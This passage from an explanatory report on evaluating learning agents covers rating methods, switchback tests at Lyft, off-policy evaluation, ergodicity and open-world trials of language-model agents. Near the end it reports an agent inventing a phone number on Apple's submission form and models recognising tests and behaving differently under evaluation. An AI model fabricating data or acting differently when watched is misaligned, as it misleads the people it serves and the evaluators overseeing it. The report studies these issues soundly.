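Suppose rock is at (2, 0), scissors at (−1, 1.73) and paper at (−1, −1.73), all with a rating of 0. For rock against scissors, d is 2 × 1.73 − 0 × (−1) = 3.46, so the formula predicts that rock wins 97 per cent of the time. It gives the same figure for scissors against paper and for paper against rock. The coordinates improve the predictions, but they can't produce a ranking where none exists.

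### Pools full of near-copies

An average also depends on which agents are in the pool. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99 per cent of the time. The natural logarithm of 99-to-1 odds is 4.6, so each agent has one result of +4.6, one of −4.6 and a 0 against itself, and all three average 0. Adding an exact copy of C raises B's average to +1.15, because B beats both copies, and lowers A's to −1.15, because A loses to both. B now appears to be the best agent, although no agent's play has changed.

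Balduzzi and colleagues introduced Nash averaging to prevent this. It imagines two players who each choose a mixture of agents from the pool, and whose payoff is the average log-odds that their mixture beats the other. The method looks for a mixture p* that no other mixture beats on average. If there are several, it chooses the most evenly spread one. An agent's score is its average result against that mixture:

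score_i = Σ_j p*_j ln(w_ij / w_ji)

where w_ij is the chance that i beats j. In the example, A and B each have a weight of one third and the two copies of C have one sixth each, so every agent again scores 0.

Balduzzi and colleagues also applied a version of the method to 20 players, including humans, on 54 Atari games. One side chose players and the other chose the games that were hardest for them. Humans tied for first place with the best agents of the time. Every player with a positive weight in the mixture ties for first by construction, so the informative result is that humans had a positive weight. Ordinary averages had suggested that the agents were better than people, which Balduzzi and colleagues attribute to a selection of games that suited the agents.

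Nash averaging can make scores hard to track over time because the mixture can jump when the data change slightly. In a three-agent example from Balduzzi and colleagues, the weights are close to (½, 0, ½) on one side of a threshold and (1, 0, 0) on the other, so one more batch of games could change the standard for every agent. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the mixture may give weight to only a few tasks even when many are available.

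Voting methods are an alternative that uses only the order of the agents' scores, so the games don't need a common scale. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes how each Atari game can be treated as a voter that ranks the agents by their average scores. The drawback is that a narrow lead counts as much as a huge one.

The problem of copies now matters for language models. On Chatbot Arena, users submit prompts and pick the better of two models' answers, and the site turns these choices into Elo-style ratings. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers who keep releasing whichever model gets the highest rating. Under Elo, the models came to specialise in the skills that the prompts tested most often. If 60 per cent of prompts test coding and 10 per cent test translation, a given improvement in coding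 raises the average score six times as much as the same improvement in translation.

Liu and colleagues extended the game-theoretic approach to three players. One chooses prompts and earns more when a prompt clearly separates two models. The other two choose models and compete to give the better answer. A rule for selecting among equilibria makes exact copies share the weight of the original. In a test with 17 models and 500 prompts, they added repeated prompts on which the top model did badly. The model fell well down the Elo ranking after 250 additions, but it stayed in first place under their method even after 500 additions.

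Without the additions, the two methods ranked the models similarly, so the remedy matters mostly when the prompts are skewed or someone is manipulating them. The top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, also judged all the answers, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own. Their guarantee covers only exact copies, although rankings changed gradually when they tried near-copies.

Whether repeated prompts should count only once depends on how the prompts were collected. If 250 people ask for help with the same kind of spreadsheet, counting their prompts once discards information about what users need. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* observes that a method that ignores copies of tasks leaves no way to give important tasks more weight. Elo is the better choice if the prompts are a fair sample of use, and an equilibrium rating is safer if people with a reason to influence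 the result can add prompts.

### XLand and tasks with incomparable rewards

Ratings need opponents or at least pairs of answers to compare. Most games in DeepMind's XLand have other players, but the goals vary too much for returns to be directly comparable across games. XLand generates three-dimensional worlds and goals such as holding a purple sphere or staying out of an opponent's sight. The agent earns 1 for every step on which its goal is met, for up to 900 steps. A return of 100 could be excellent in a game where the goal is very hard to achieve and very poor in one where the agent starts next to the sphere it has to hold.

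In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) divide an agent's return in each game by an estimate of the best achievable return. The true best is unknown, so they use the return of the best mixture of their trained agents. They then take every percentile of the normalised scores from the lowest score up to the median. One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high at every one of these percentiles and higher at one or more.

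An invented example with four games shows the effect.

| Game | Estimated best | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 760 | 560 |
| 2 | 400 | 360 | 280 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 12 |

P has the higher average return, 280 against 228. After normalisation, P scores 0.95, 0.90, 0 and 0, and Q scores 0.70, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.60. Q is ahead at every percentile up to the median, so it counts as better. The measure is designed to favour broad competence over excellence in a few games. Often neither agent is ahead at all of these percentiles, and then the method gives no ranking.

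Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, each learning partly from the previous generation's best agent. They used a validation set of generated tasks to guide training, but its standard changed with each generation as new agents joined the pool of opponents and raised the estimates of the best return. Only the generated test set allowed comparisons between generations, because it kept the same 1,678 combinations of world and game and the same seven co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. After the second generation, the best agent earned some reward in 91 per cent of test tasks, and its scores at the 10th percentile and the median were 23 and 79 per cent. By the fifth generation, these figures were 95, 82 and 112 per cent.

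A median of 112 per cent means that the agent had exceeded the estimated best return. The fixed scale could still show that later agents were better, but it could no longer show how far they were from the best possible play. If the true best return in a game were 150 and the estimate were 100, an agent that scored 112 would still be about a quarter short of the true best.

The evaluators also wrote 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of training. These included hide and seek, capture the flag, and stopping a ball from rolling down a slope. Failure on one of these tasks is much easier to interpret than failure on a randomly generated one. The final agent averaged 585 points on them. No agent can earn more than 900, so this is at least 65 per cent of the best possible score. That figure doesn't depend on any estimate, so it can't go out of date. But all 42 tasks use XLand's physics and objects,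 so they test generalisation only within that world.

### Progress when the tasks never run out

If a system generates new tasks forever, no fixed set can represent them all. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) traces the difficulty to 1969, when a writer named Reader argued that nobody could prove a machine intelligent by comparing it with people task by task, because the comparison would never end. The paper defines a process as open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer considers new, over an infinite horizon.

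Novelty is a poor measure of ability, however. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) describes a hypothetical system that generates mazes without end and gives its agent more memory as they grow. Every maze is new, but the agent learns only to solve mazes. Counting the tasks on which the agent has improved doesn't help, because the count can keep rising as the agent struggles with each new maze and then solves it. Jiang and colleagues concluded that there was no commonly accepted measure of open-ended learning.

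One definition counts agent A as more general than agent B on a given set of tasks if A performs acceptably on more of them and at least matches B wherever B is acceptable. This resembles XLand's rule, and it also requires the evaluator to stop the generator and fix a set of tasks before comparing agents.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, measure progress by how much an agent must know to earn its reward. For an expected reward of ρ, they define the bit-equivalent as

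B_ρ = min I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A with expected reward of at least ρ

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, and the mutual information I(θ; A) measures how strongly the choice of action depends on them. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow at least in proportion to time.

For example, identifying the best of 1,000 slot machines takes at most 10 bits, whether it pays one pound or a million. The agent can acquire only a limited amount of useful knowledge, so the problem isn't open-ended. Zhu and Van Roy contrast this with an endless row of switches whose unknown values average −1. The agent may turn on any finite number of them, and it receives the sum of their values plus some noise. About one switch in six has a positive value, so there is always more to learn that would increase the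 reward. A variant in which every reward is 0 or 1 is also open-ended, so open-endedness doesn't require rewards that grow without limit.

This definition answers the maze objection in principle, because new tasks count only if earning more reward requires more knowledge. But so far it covers only bandit problems, and calculating it requires a probability distribution over everything the agent might not know. Nobody has such a distribution for XLand or the real world.

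### Choosing a fixed point

Each of the available anchors keeps a different comparison valid, and each wears out in its own way.

| Anchor | Comparison it keeps valid | How it decays |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version of the environment | Old and new agents under the same rules | Users move to newer versions, and developers adapt their agents to the old one |
| Reference agents | Strength against the same opponents | New agents outgrow them, and updates put them at a disadvantage |
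| Held-out tasks | Success on the same tasks | Agents reach the maximum, or the tasks leak into training |
| Human baseline | Agents against people who adapt to each new version | The people taking part change, and agents become too strong for people to tell apart |

Keeping the game version fixed can make human opponents a weaker benchmark. If OpenAI had kept Dota 2 at its June 2018 version, ratings from different months would have been directly comparable. But professional players use the latest version, so the agent would have faced opponents who were out of practice on the old one, and a win would have been less impressive.

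Evaluators can partly solve this problem by running the same agents under both the old and new standards. Suppose an agent beats a reference agent in 60 per cent of games, then wins 75 per cent after an update and a month of training on the new version. The developers can run the same two agents on the old version. If the agent wins 75 per cent there too, its gain doesn't depend on the update. If it still wins only 60 per cent, the gain is specific to the new version, and the developers can train the reference agent on that version to see how much of its disadvantage came from lack of practice. The method also works for tasks. Before retiring a worn-out test, which developers of benchmarks for language-model agents increasingly have to do, they can run several agents on both the old test and its successor. This requires a working copy of the old environment, which an evaluator has to save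 before the update arrives.

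## Measuring an agent in live operation

Evaluators can save an old version of a game and reuse it, but they can't recreate the conditions in a city on a particular Friday evening. In live tests, they have to compare policies while demand, weather and competitors change for reasons unrelated to the agent.

### Why simple comparisons fail

Suppose a ride-hailing company finds a driver for 60 per cent of requests in the morning rush and 80 per cent at midday, an average of 70. A new matching policy would add 6 points at any hour. The company introduces it in a week when a rail strike lowers both figures by 10 points, so with the new policy they come to 56 and 76, an average of 66. A before-and-after comparison shows a drop of 4 points, although the new policy is better.

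An A/B test avoids this problem by giving different users different policies at the same time. This works for a coding assistant such as Composer, because one programmer's suggestions rarely affect another programmer. It can mislead in ride-hailing, because passengers compete for the same drivers. Suppose 100 people want a ride, 80 drivers are free, and the new policy only claims drivers faster. If half the passengers get the new policy, all 50 of them find a driver, but only 30 of the other 50 do. The test shows success rates of 100 and 60 per cent, but if everyone had the new policy, 80 people would find a driver, the same as before.

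Comparing two groups of passengers can also understate a policy's benefit. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy at Lyft that spreads drivers better across a city. This helps passengers in both groups, so the difference between them doesn't include all of the benefit.

### Switchback experiments

A switchback experiment gives everyone in a city the same policy and switches the whole city back and forth between the old policy and the new one. In its basic form, it has four steps:

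1. Divide the test period in each city into blocks of, say, four hours.
2. Toss a coin for each block to decide which policy runs.
3. Record the results, and discard those close to a switch.
4. Subtract the old policy's average from the new policy's average.

Lyft tosses the coin only for every other block and gives the next block the other policy. A week later, it swaps the policies in every block. In the ride-hailing example, one pair of blocks with the strike in the second week could give the following results.

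| Block | Week 1 | Week 2 (strike) |
|---|---|---|
| Morning rush | Old policy, 60 | New policy, 56 |
| Midday | New policy, 86 | Old policy, 70 |

The new policy averages 71 and the old one 65, a difference equal to the true gain of 6 points. Using week 1 alone would have given a gain of 26, because the new policy ran at the easier time of day that week.

Pairing doesn't cancel the effects of every event. If the strike had lowered the result by 20 points in the morning and had no effect at midday, this schedule would have shown a loss of 4 points. If the coin had landed the other way, it would have shown a gain of 16. The average of the two is again 6. Over many blocks and cities, the coin toss makes unexpected events as likely to favour one policy as the other.

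Carry-over is harder to deal with. When the policy changes, the drivers are still where the previous policy put them. Suppose the 6-point gain builds up steadily over two hours after the new policy starts and fades equally slowly after it stops. If the city switches every four hours, the new policy's blocks show an average gain of 4.5 points, and the old policy's blocks show a leftover gain of 1.5 points. The measured difference would be 3 points, half the true effect. Discarding the first two hours of each block corrects this but leaves only half the data.

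Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, worked out how often to toss the coin. If the test has T periods and carry-over lasts m periods, their estimate of the gain is

gain = 1/(T−m) Σ Y_t [ N_t / P(N_t = 1) − O_t / P(O_t = 1) ], for t = m+1 to T

where Y_t is the result in period t. N_t is 1 if the new policy has run throughout period t and the m periods before it, and 0 otherwise. O_t is the same for the old policy. Dividing by the probability makes up for the periods that don't count. The estimate is correct on average however conditions vary during the test, provided carry-over doesn't last longer than m.

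When a coin toss decides which policy runs next, frequent tosses leave few periods in which one policy has run long enough for the previous policy's effects (the carry-over) to fade, while rare tosses leave few independent comparisons. Bojinov and colleagues show that the best design for the worst possible pattern of results is to toss a fair coin about once per carry-over length, with the first and last blocks twice as long. If carry-over lasts two hours and the test lasts twelve, the tosses come at the start of hours 1, 5, 7 and 9.

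Strict alternation is risky because results often follow a daily cycle. If a platform switches every hour, the hour from 8 to 9 a.m. gets the same policy every day, and the morning peak can look like an effect of that policy. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (Hu, 2026) makes the length of each run random instead. The chance of a switch is low while carry-over may persist and much higher afterwards. In long tests, this reduces the worst-case mean squared error by at least 32 per cent compared with tossing a coin to choose the policy for each block of equal length.

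*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that a switchback experiment can produce many observations from relatively few independent assignments. Two weeks of four-hour blocks, for example, give only 84 blocks per city, even if the city has a million rides. Carry-over may also never end completely, and *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that any fixed cut-off can then leave a bias. For example, a passenger who gives up on the service after a long wait may stay away for months, and the service then loses their rides under both policies.

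### Lyft's matching system

Lyft began redesigning its matching in early 2020, when the pandemic sharply reduced demand for rides. Drivers stayed at first and then left. Over the next two years passengers gradually returned, but not always at the same time or in the same places as drivers. The company concluded that its algorithms had to adapt to shocks and cope with a long shortage of drivers.

The new system estimates V(s), the amount that a free driver at a particular place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the value there is $225. In simplified form, the system updates the value after each match by

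V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ^d V(s′) − V(s) ]

where r is the fare, d the length of the trip, s′ the place and time at which it ends, and α the learning rate. Suppose a trip from Oakland pays $45 and ends where a driver's value is $200. With α = 0.1 and no discounting, the Oakland value rises by 0.1 × (45 + 200 − 225) = $2. Every few seconds, the system collects all waiting passengers and free drivers and chooses the matches with the largest total gain, which it calculates from the same bracketed quantity after allowing for cancellations.

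Earlier systems learned such values from stored data and then left them unchanged for about a week, while Lyft's system updates them continuously. In Miami, values rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when demand increased and drivers were scarce, and were close to the previous week's again by the end of the week.

In 2021, Lyft ran switchback tests for weeks in most of its markets. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after the new policy started, so Lyft had to use time blocks longer than four hours, which is unusual for the company and slowed the tests. The share of requests with no available driver fell by 13 per cent, passenger cancellations fell by 3 per cent, and the share of five-star ratings rose by 1 per cent. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at over $30 million a year and introduced the system in all its markets.

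This is strong evidence that the system was better in 2021, since both policies faced the same disrupted market. The revenue figure is less certain because it comes from Lyft's internal models, which scale up a short test to a year, and the published table gives no margins of error. The test also took place during a shortage of drivers. Azagirre and colleagues say that sending the nearest driver works especially badly when few are free, so the system's advantage may have shrunk as drivers returned.

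### Estimating a policy's value from old logs

Switchbacks expose real passengers to an unproven policy. Off-policy evaluation avoids this by estimating a new policy's value from logs of the old one. If the log contains n situations x_i, actions a_i and rewards r_i, the basic estimate is

value = (1/n) Σ [ π_new(a_i|x_i) / π_old(a_i|x_i) ] r_i

The importance weight is the new policy's probability of taking an action divided by the old policy's, so actions count more if the new policy would take them more often than the old one did. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner started in the kitchen on 80 of 100 mornings, earning a reward of 5 each time, and in the hall on the other 20, earning 10 each time. A new policy would start in the hall 80 per cent of the time and in the kitchen otherwise. Each hall morning gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each kitchen morning a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the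 new policy's estimated average reward is (20 × 4 × 10 + 80 × 0.25 × 5)/100 = 9.

The method can't assess actions that the old policy never took. For sequences of actions, the weights multiply, so if the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 logged actions, the record of that sequence has a weight of about a million. A few records can then determine the whole estimate.

Even with unlimited data, the formula estimates only what the policy would have earned while the log was recorded. If the owner later lays a thick rug and starting in the hall then earns only 4, the new policy's true value is 4.2, but the estimate is still 9. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) lets analysts monitor several candidate policies as a log grows, but it too assumes that the policies' values stay constant.

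If the environment changes while the log is being recorded, ignoring dates causes further errors. *Learning Deployable Causal Action Geometry under Temporal Non-Stationarity* (2026) warns that pooled data can reverse the ranking of actions. Suppose action A earns 10 in summer and 4 in winter, and action B earns 1 less in each season. If the old policy chose B 90 times out of 100 in summer and 10 times out of 100 in winter, and A otherwise, B's pooled average is 8.4 and A's is 4.6. Importance weights that use the old policy's probabilities for each season correct the ranking, but they don't predict what the actions will earn next year.

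### Forecasting from a changing log

No method can forecast arbitrary change, so every method has to assume some regularity. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, assume that the way the world changes stays the same. Under this assumption, if J_i is the new policy's expected return in episode i, the distribution of J_{i+1} depends only on J_i and on which policy runs in episode i. An extension allows the distribution to depend on several past episodes.

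In one example, a robot earns a reward of 8 a day by walking or 10 by running, but running wears out its motors. Suppose each day of running cuts all later rewards by 1 per cent. A robot that always runs earns about 634 in 100 days, while one that always walks earns 800. In the log of a robot that ran one day in five, the reward for running falls by only about 0.2 per cent a day. Extending that trend predicts a daily reward of 8.2 after 100 days of constant running, but the true figure is about 3.7.

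The method, OPEN, corrects for this in four steps:

1. For each past episode, it uses importance weights to estimate what the new policy would have earned.
2. It weights the next episode's estimate again, to account for the different wear that the new policy would have caused.
3. It smooths each noisy estimate with the help of the one before it, because noise in the input would make the trend look weaker than it is.
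4. It fits a rule that predicts each episode's return from the previous one, and applies the rule repeatedly to forecast the future.

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on the robot and on simulations of a car with engine wear, diabetes treatment and air ambulances, with 30 trials for each speed of change. The error of a standard estimator that ignores change grew as change sped up. An earlier method that allows only for outside causes did better, and OPEN generally did better still, even on the diabetes task, where the agent caused none of the change. However, OPEN's estimates sometimes varied widely when change was fast. The assumption is also hard to check before it fails. For example, a log of Lyft rides from 2019 would have contained no pattern that could predict rides in the spring of 2020.

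Later work relies on weaker or different regularities. *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (Liu, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) uses old data as auxiliary information in a regression, which avoids the large bias that makes ordinary confidence intervals invalid. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) relies on recurring conditions. To forecast next Monday, for example, the method gives extra weight to past Mondays and separately models whatever the day of the week doesn't explain. Finer categories, such as Mondays in December, reduce bias but leave less data.

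Shimizu and colleagues also used their method to learn policies from one month of a video app's logs, then estimated the policies' value in the following month. The better version of their method scored 1.67, and the best alternative scored 1.48. Across ten runs, the standard deviations were 0.63 and 0.31, so the advantage is uncertain. In simulations where seasons explained little of the change, the method did no better than conventional ones.

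### One life instead of many seeds

Researchers can run an agent with a hundred seeds and report the average, but an owner usually has one agent with one history. If the process is ergodic, the average over time in a single long run equals the average over many runs. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses a betting game to show how far apart the two averages can be when the process is not ergodic.

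An agent starts with 100 points and bets its whole total on a fair coin each round. Heads raises the total by 50 per cent and tails cuts it by 40 per cent. The expected total grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical run has about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies the total by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds, the expected total is about 13,150 points, while the median run has about half a point. Only about one run in a hundred ends above the expected total.

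*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) proves that staking everything in this game maximises the expected total, while staking a quarter maximises the expected logarithm of the total. With a quarter at stake, the median run grows to about 186 points in 100 rounds, and the expected total is about 346. Staking everything has a far higher expected total, so a ranking by expected return would favour it even though it ruins most agents. When researchers trained PPO on this game, its policies were less reckless than staking everything, but the agents still ended with less than they started with.

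Continuing evaluation, which measures the average reward per step over an agent's whole life, has the same problem. Baumann and colleagues point out that this measure still takes an expectation over runs, which again favours the full stake.

Their other example has a simpler remedy. A delivery robot earns 90 points a trip by a direct route, with a 1 per cent risk that someone destroys it, or 80 points by a safe one. The direct route has the higher average per trip, about 89 points. But a destroyed robot earns nothing more, so from the 23rd trip onwards the safe route has the higher expected total. The evaluator only needs to stop replacing destroyed robots and run the test for longer. In the betting game, a longer test widens the gap between the average and the typical run.

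The average is the right measure for owners who can pool results across many agents. A company with 10,000 betting agents that shared their points equally after each round would grow by nearly 5 per cent a round. For a patient or a person with one robot, who can't pool results, an evaluator should report the median, the worst runs and the share of runs that end in failure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical essay that uses the same game, cautions that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems.

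Baumann and colleagues describe three remedies: transforming the returns before training, adding the long-run growth rate to the objective, and making the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode. *Beyond expected value* (2025) takes the second approach and estimates the growth rate directly from observed rewards. So far, researchers have tried these remedies only in fairly simple environments, and there is no established measure of how non-ergodic a benchmark is.

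Tests can at least preserve an agent's history. In the protocol that Meinert and colleagues propose, changes to the world, such as used-up resources, persist for the whole run, and each seed is a separate life with a new learner. *No Reset* (2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents. It removes the resets between tasks in two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, but keeps the same tasks and graders. Accuracy dropped for some models. The agents saved effort by reusing scripts and earlier findings, but they also carried unchecked assumptions into later tasks.

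### How long a test of a learning agent stays valid

Another problem with testing a learning agent is that it may change before the test ends. At Composer's pace of up to one release every five hours, a four-week switchback would span about 134 versions, and its result would average over versions no longer in use.

Such a test is still useful because it measures how well the learning rule works under the conditions of those four weeks. Lyft ran a test of this kind, and its result can remain valid after the driver values have changed, as long as the rule continues to produce good values. But an agent that learns well for a month can collapse later, as PPO did on the simulated ant, and a month-long test would not reveal that.

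Logs are less helpful for evaluating an agent that is still learning. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) points out that standard off-policy evaluation gives the value of a fixed policy and can't show how fast an agent will learn with a particular reward. A learning agent also needs data from its own choices, and the log contains only data from the old policy's choices.

### Should deployed agents keep learning?

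Behdin and colleagues argue that agents should keep learning after deployment if the environment is too complex for them to find an optimal policy with the resources they have, and if a trustworthy reward signal is still available. In such an environment, no policy the agent can find is best in every situation, so an agent that stops learning gives up reward it could have had. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed policy fails as friction increases, while an agent that keeps learning maintains its performance.

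The case for frozen policies is that developers can test them extensively, list their failures and know what they are releasing. Azagirre and colleagues concede that it is hard to trust an algorithm that can change itself. Lyft let its system learn only a set of driver values, and avoided using deep neural networks for these values because the networks were not transparent enough for such a critical system.

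Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy isn't a safe alternative, because it either gets worse as the world changes or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. This is a good argument against freezing a policy and never checking it again, but a weaker one against freezing it and regularly re-testing and replacing it. They accept that regular retraining is also a form of learning, but object that people decide when to retrain and may do so too late.

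The better choice depends partly on how fast the environment drifts. Suppose a frozen policy loses a further d points of daily reward for each day since its last update, and every update, including its tests, costs c points. With an update every T days, the average daily loss is roughly

dT/2 + c/T

which is smallest when T = √(2c/d). If d is 0.1 and c is 20, the best interval is 20 days and the loss is 2 points a day. An agent that learns continuously is worth having if its untested updates cost less than that on average. If drift is ten times faster, the loss from freezing rises to about 6.3 points a day, and the case for continual learning becomes stronger. But a single disastrous update could outweigh years of such savings, and an owner with only one agent can't average it away.

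In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a combination of the two approaches. The agent learns while in use, people analyse its data between deployments, and a revised agent then replaces it. Gazi and colleagues accept that a fixed policy can be enough, as it was for the agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. That agent's developers had a highly realistic simulator, and the game's rules and physics stayed much the same from race to race. An app that sends health advice has neither advantage. Its users differ and change, and they may delete it if it experiments on them too much.

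A language-model agent that adapts through its context can still change when its parameters are frozen. Run and Ding argue that evaluators should test the model together with its interaction history, memory and feedback loop, so developers would have to re-test the agent when they change any of these.

For agents that keep learning, Behdin and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy that operators can activate if the agent behaves unexpectedly. The fallback can also serve as a permanent comparison. If a ride-hailing company randomly assigns 5% of its four-hour blocks to a frozen policy, it gets about two such blocks per city each week. If the learning agent is 6 points better, using the frozen policy in those blocks lowers average performance by 0.3 points. A company in one city would need months to detect a small decline in the agent's advantage, but a company in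 100 cities would have about 210 comparison blocks every week.

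## Evaluating general-purpose AI agents on real-world tasks

Lyft could compare two matching policies because both did the same job thousands of times a day. A general-purpose language-model agent may fix a bug and then fill in a customs form, so it has no single repeated task to measure. Developers have mostly relied on benchmarks with hundreds of automatically graded tasks. When the agents also train with reinforcement learning, these benchmarks tend to stop being useful within a year or two.

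### Why gradable tasks wear out

Reinforcement learning and automatic benchmarks both need a reward that a computer can calculate many thousands of times. For a coding task, a program can run the agent's code against a set of tests and return 1 if it passes them all. Kapoor and colleagues therefore argue that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a platform for reinforcement learning.

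An agent's scores can rise without any cheating if its training tasks have the same format and the same kind of grader as the test tasks. The agent gets better at tasks of that form, much as CoinRun agents got better at new levels from the generator used in training. It may be no better at work that nobody can grade automatically, such as deciding what to build.

Test items also leak into training data, either directly or as close paraphrases. SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of coding agents from 2024 to 2026, was especially exposed to this because it uses public projects whose programmers' fixes are also public. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, each of its 500 tasks comes from a reported issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent has to change the project's code to resolve the issue.

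OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so OpenAI examined the 27.6 per cent of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that models had seen tasks and solutions in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead.

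The two percentages imply that about 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty. An agent that failed these and solved all the others would score 83.6 per cent, so a score of 80.9 per cent was already close to the most that could be expected from skill alone. A score above that level could even be a bad sign, because an agent that remembers the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct answers.

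Replacing a benchmark that is no longer useful helps only temporarily. SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and several other well-known tests have had successors within the past two years, and Kapoor and colleagues note that some of these are already approaching saturation. New questions reduce leakage but don't prevent high scores. LiveCodeBench, for example, keeps adding programming problems, but *Is the cheap model good enough?* (Bennett, 2026) describes a paper in which Claude Fable 5 solved 90.4 per cent of the 100 newest hard problems in a single call.

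Benchmarks can also underrate an agent. It may be able to do a task but fail because a website requires a CAPTCHA (a test to prove that the user is human) or limits how many requests it can make. In a suite of several hundred tasks, nobody has time to remove such obstacles.

### A few long tasks instead of many short ones

Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one or a few long, real-world tasks. People may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and the evaluators then read the logs closely to see what the agent did. These evaluations differ from ordinary benchmarks along five dimensions.

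| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Sandbox | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many interdependent steps |
| Number of tasks | A large suite | One or a few |
| Human intervention | Only to set up the environment | Allowed at incidental obstacles |
| Method of evaluation | One aggregate score | Close analysis of logs |

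No single dimension decides whether an evaluation counts. Kapoor and colleagues include Anthropic's attempt to have Claude agents write a C compiler, although it ran in a sandbox, because it was a single two-week project whose results people judged in detail. The project cost about $20,000 and produced a compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, but the first problem on its public issue list was that it failed to compile a simple "Hello world" program. The project was good evidence that agents can work productively for weeks on a well-specified task, but much weaker evidence that the product meets professional standards. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to state beforehand which ability they are measuring.

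Live settings also include people who change their behaviour in response to the agent. In Project Vend, a Claude agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. The first version lost money through poor planning and excessive discounts. A later version made a profit every week, but Kapoor and colleagues recount that staff at the *Wall Street Journal* still persuaded it to give its products away. A simulated shop with customers whose behaviour was fixed would probably not have revealed this weakness.

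### An app in Apple's App Store

Kapoor and colleagues run a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) that regularly evaluates AI agents on real-world tasks. In its first trial, an agent had to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The programming was deliberately easy because the trial was meant to test whether the agent could handle the submission process, which included obtaining certificates, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and dealing with its reviewers.

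The agent consisted of the model Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a computer for long periods. In about 45 minutes, it wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online and submitted everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People intervened five times. Four of these interventions were due to an Apple rule, the researchers' requirement to approve the release, or a crash in OpenClaw. The fifth was avoidable. The agent could not find login details it had received earlier, but after the team prompted it, it found a stored key and continued.

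The trial cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing and submitting the app. The agent spent nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied, because the researchers had set it to wake every five minutes. Partway through, without prompting, it passed the checks to sub-agents and began to keep shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 to $3 an hour. The setup took another eight hours of human work and $50, but a spammer would have to do it only once. The researchers told Apple about the result four weeks before they published it.

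Apple approved the app, so a record of the outcome alone would have shown a success. The logs recorded that the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form, using a range reserved for fiction, although it had asked for help with the login details. The app also has a sound switch that does nothing, and its store page had badly formatted screenshots, so approval was a rather coarse measure of quality. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the trial gives no evidence on how the agent would have handled a rejection.

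The researchers told the agent that it was being evaluated, and they suspect this made it reluctant to ask for help. Models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. This matters little when testing whether an agent *can* publish an app, but it makes it harder to predict from a test whether the agent would invent a phone number in ordinary use.

### Research questions with no published answer

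Princeton University describes a plan for new CRUX experiments every one to two months. In August 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) reported a much harder experiment, in which agents tried to do original research. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model is built for. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work.

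Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent couldn't find the answer online, and the graders had spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer review is a weaker measure. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

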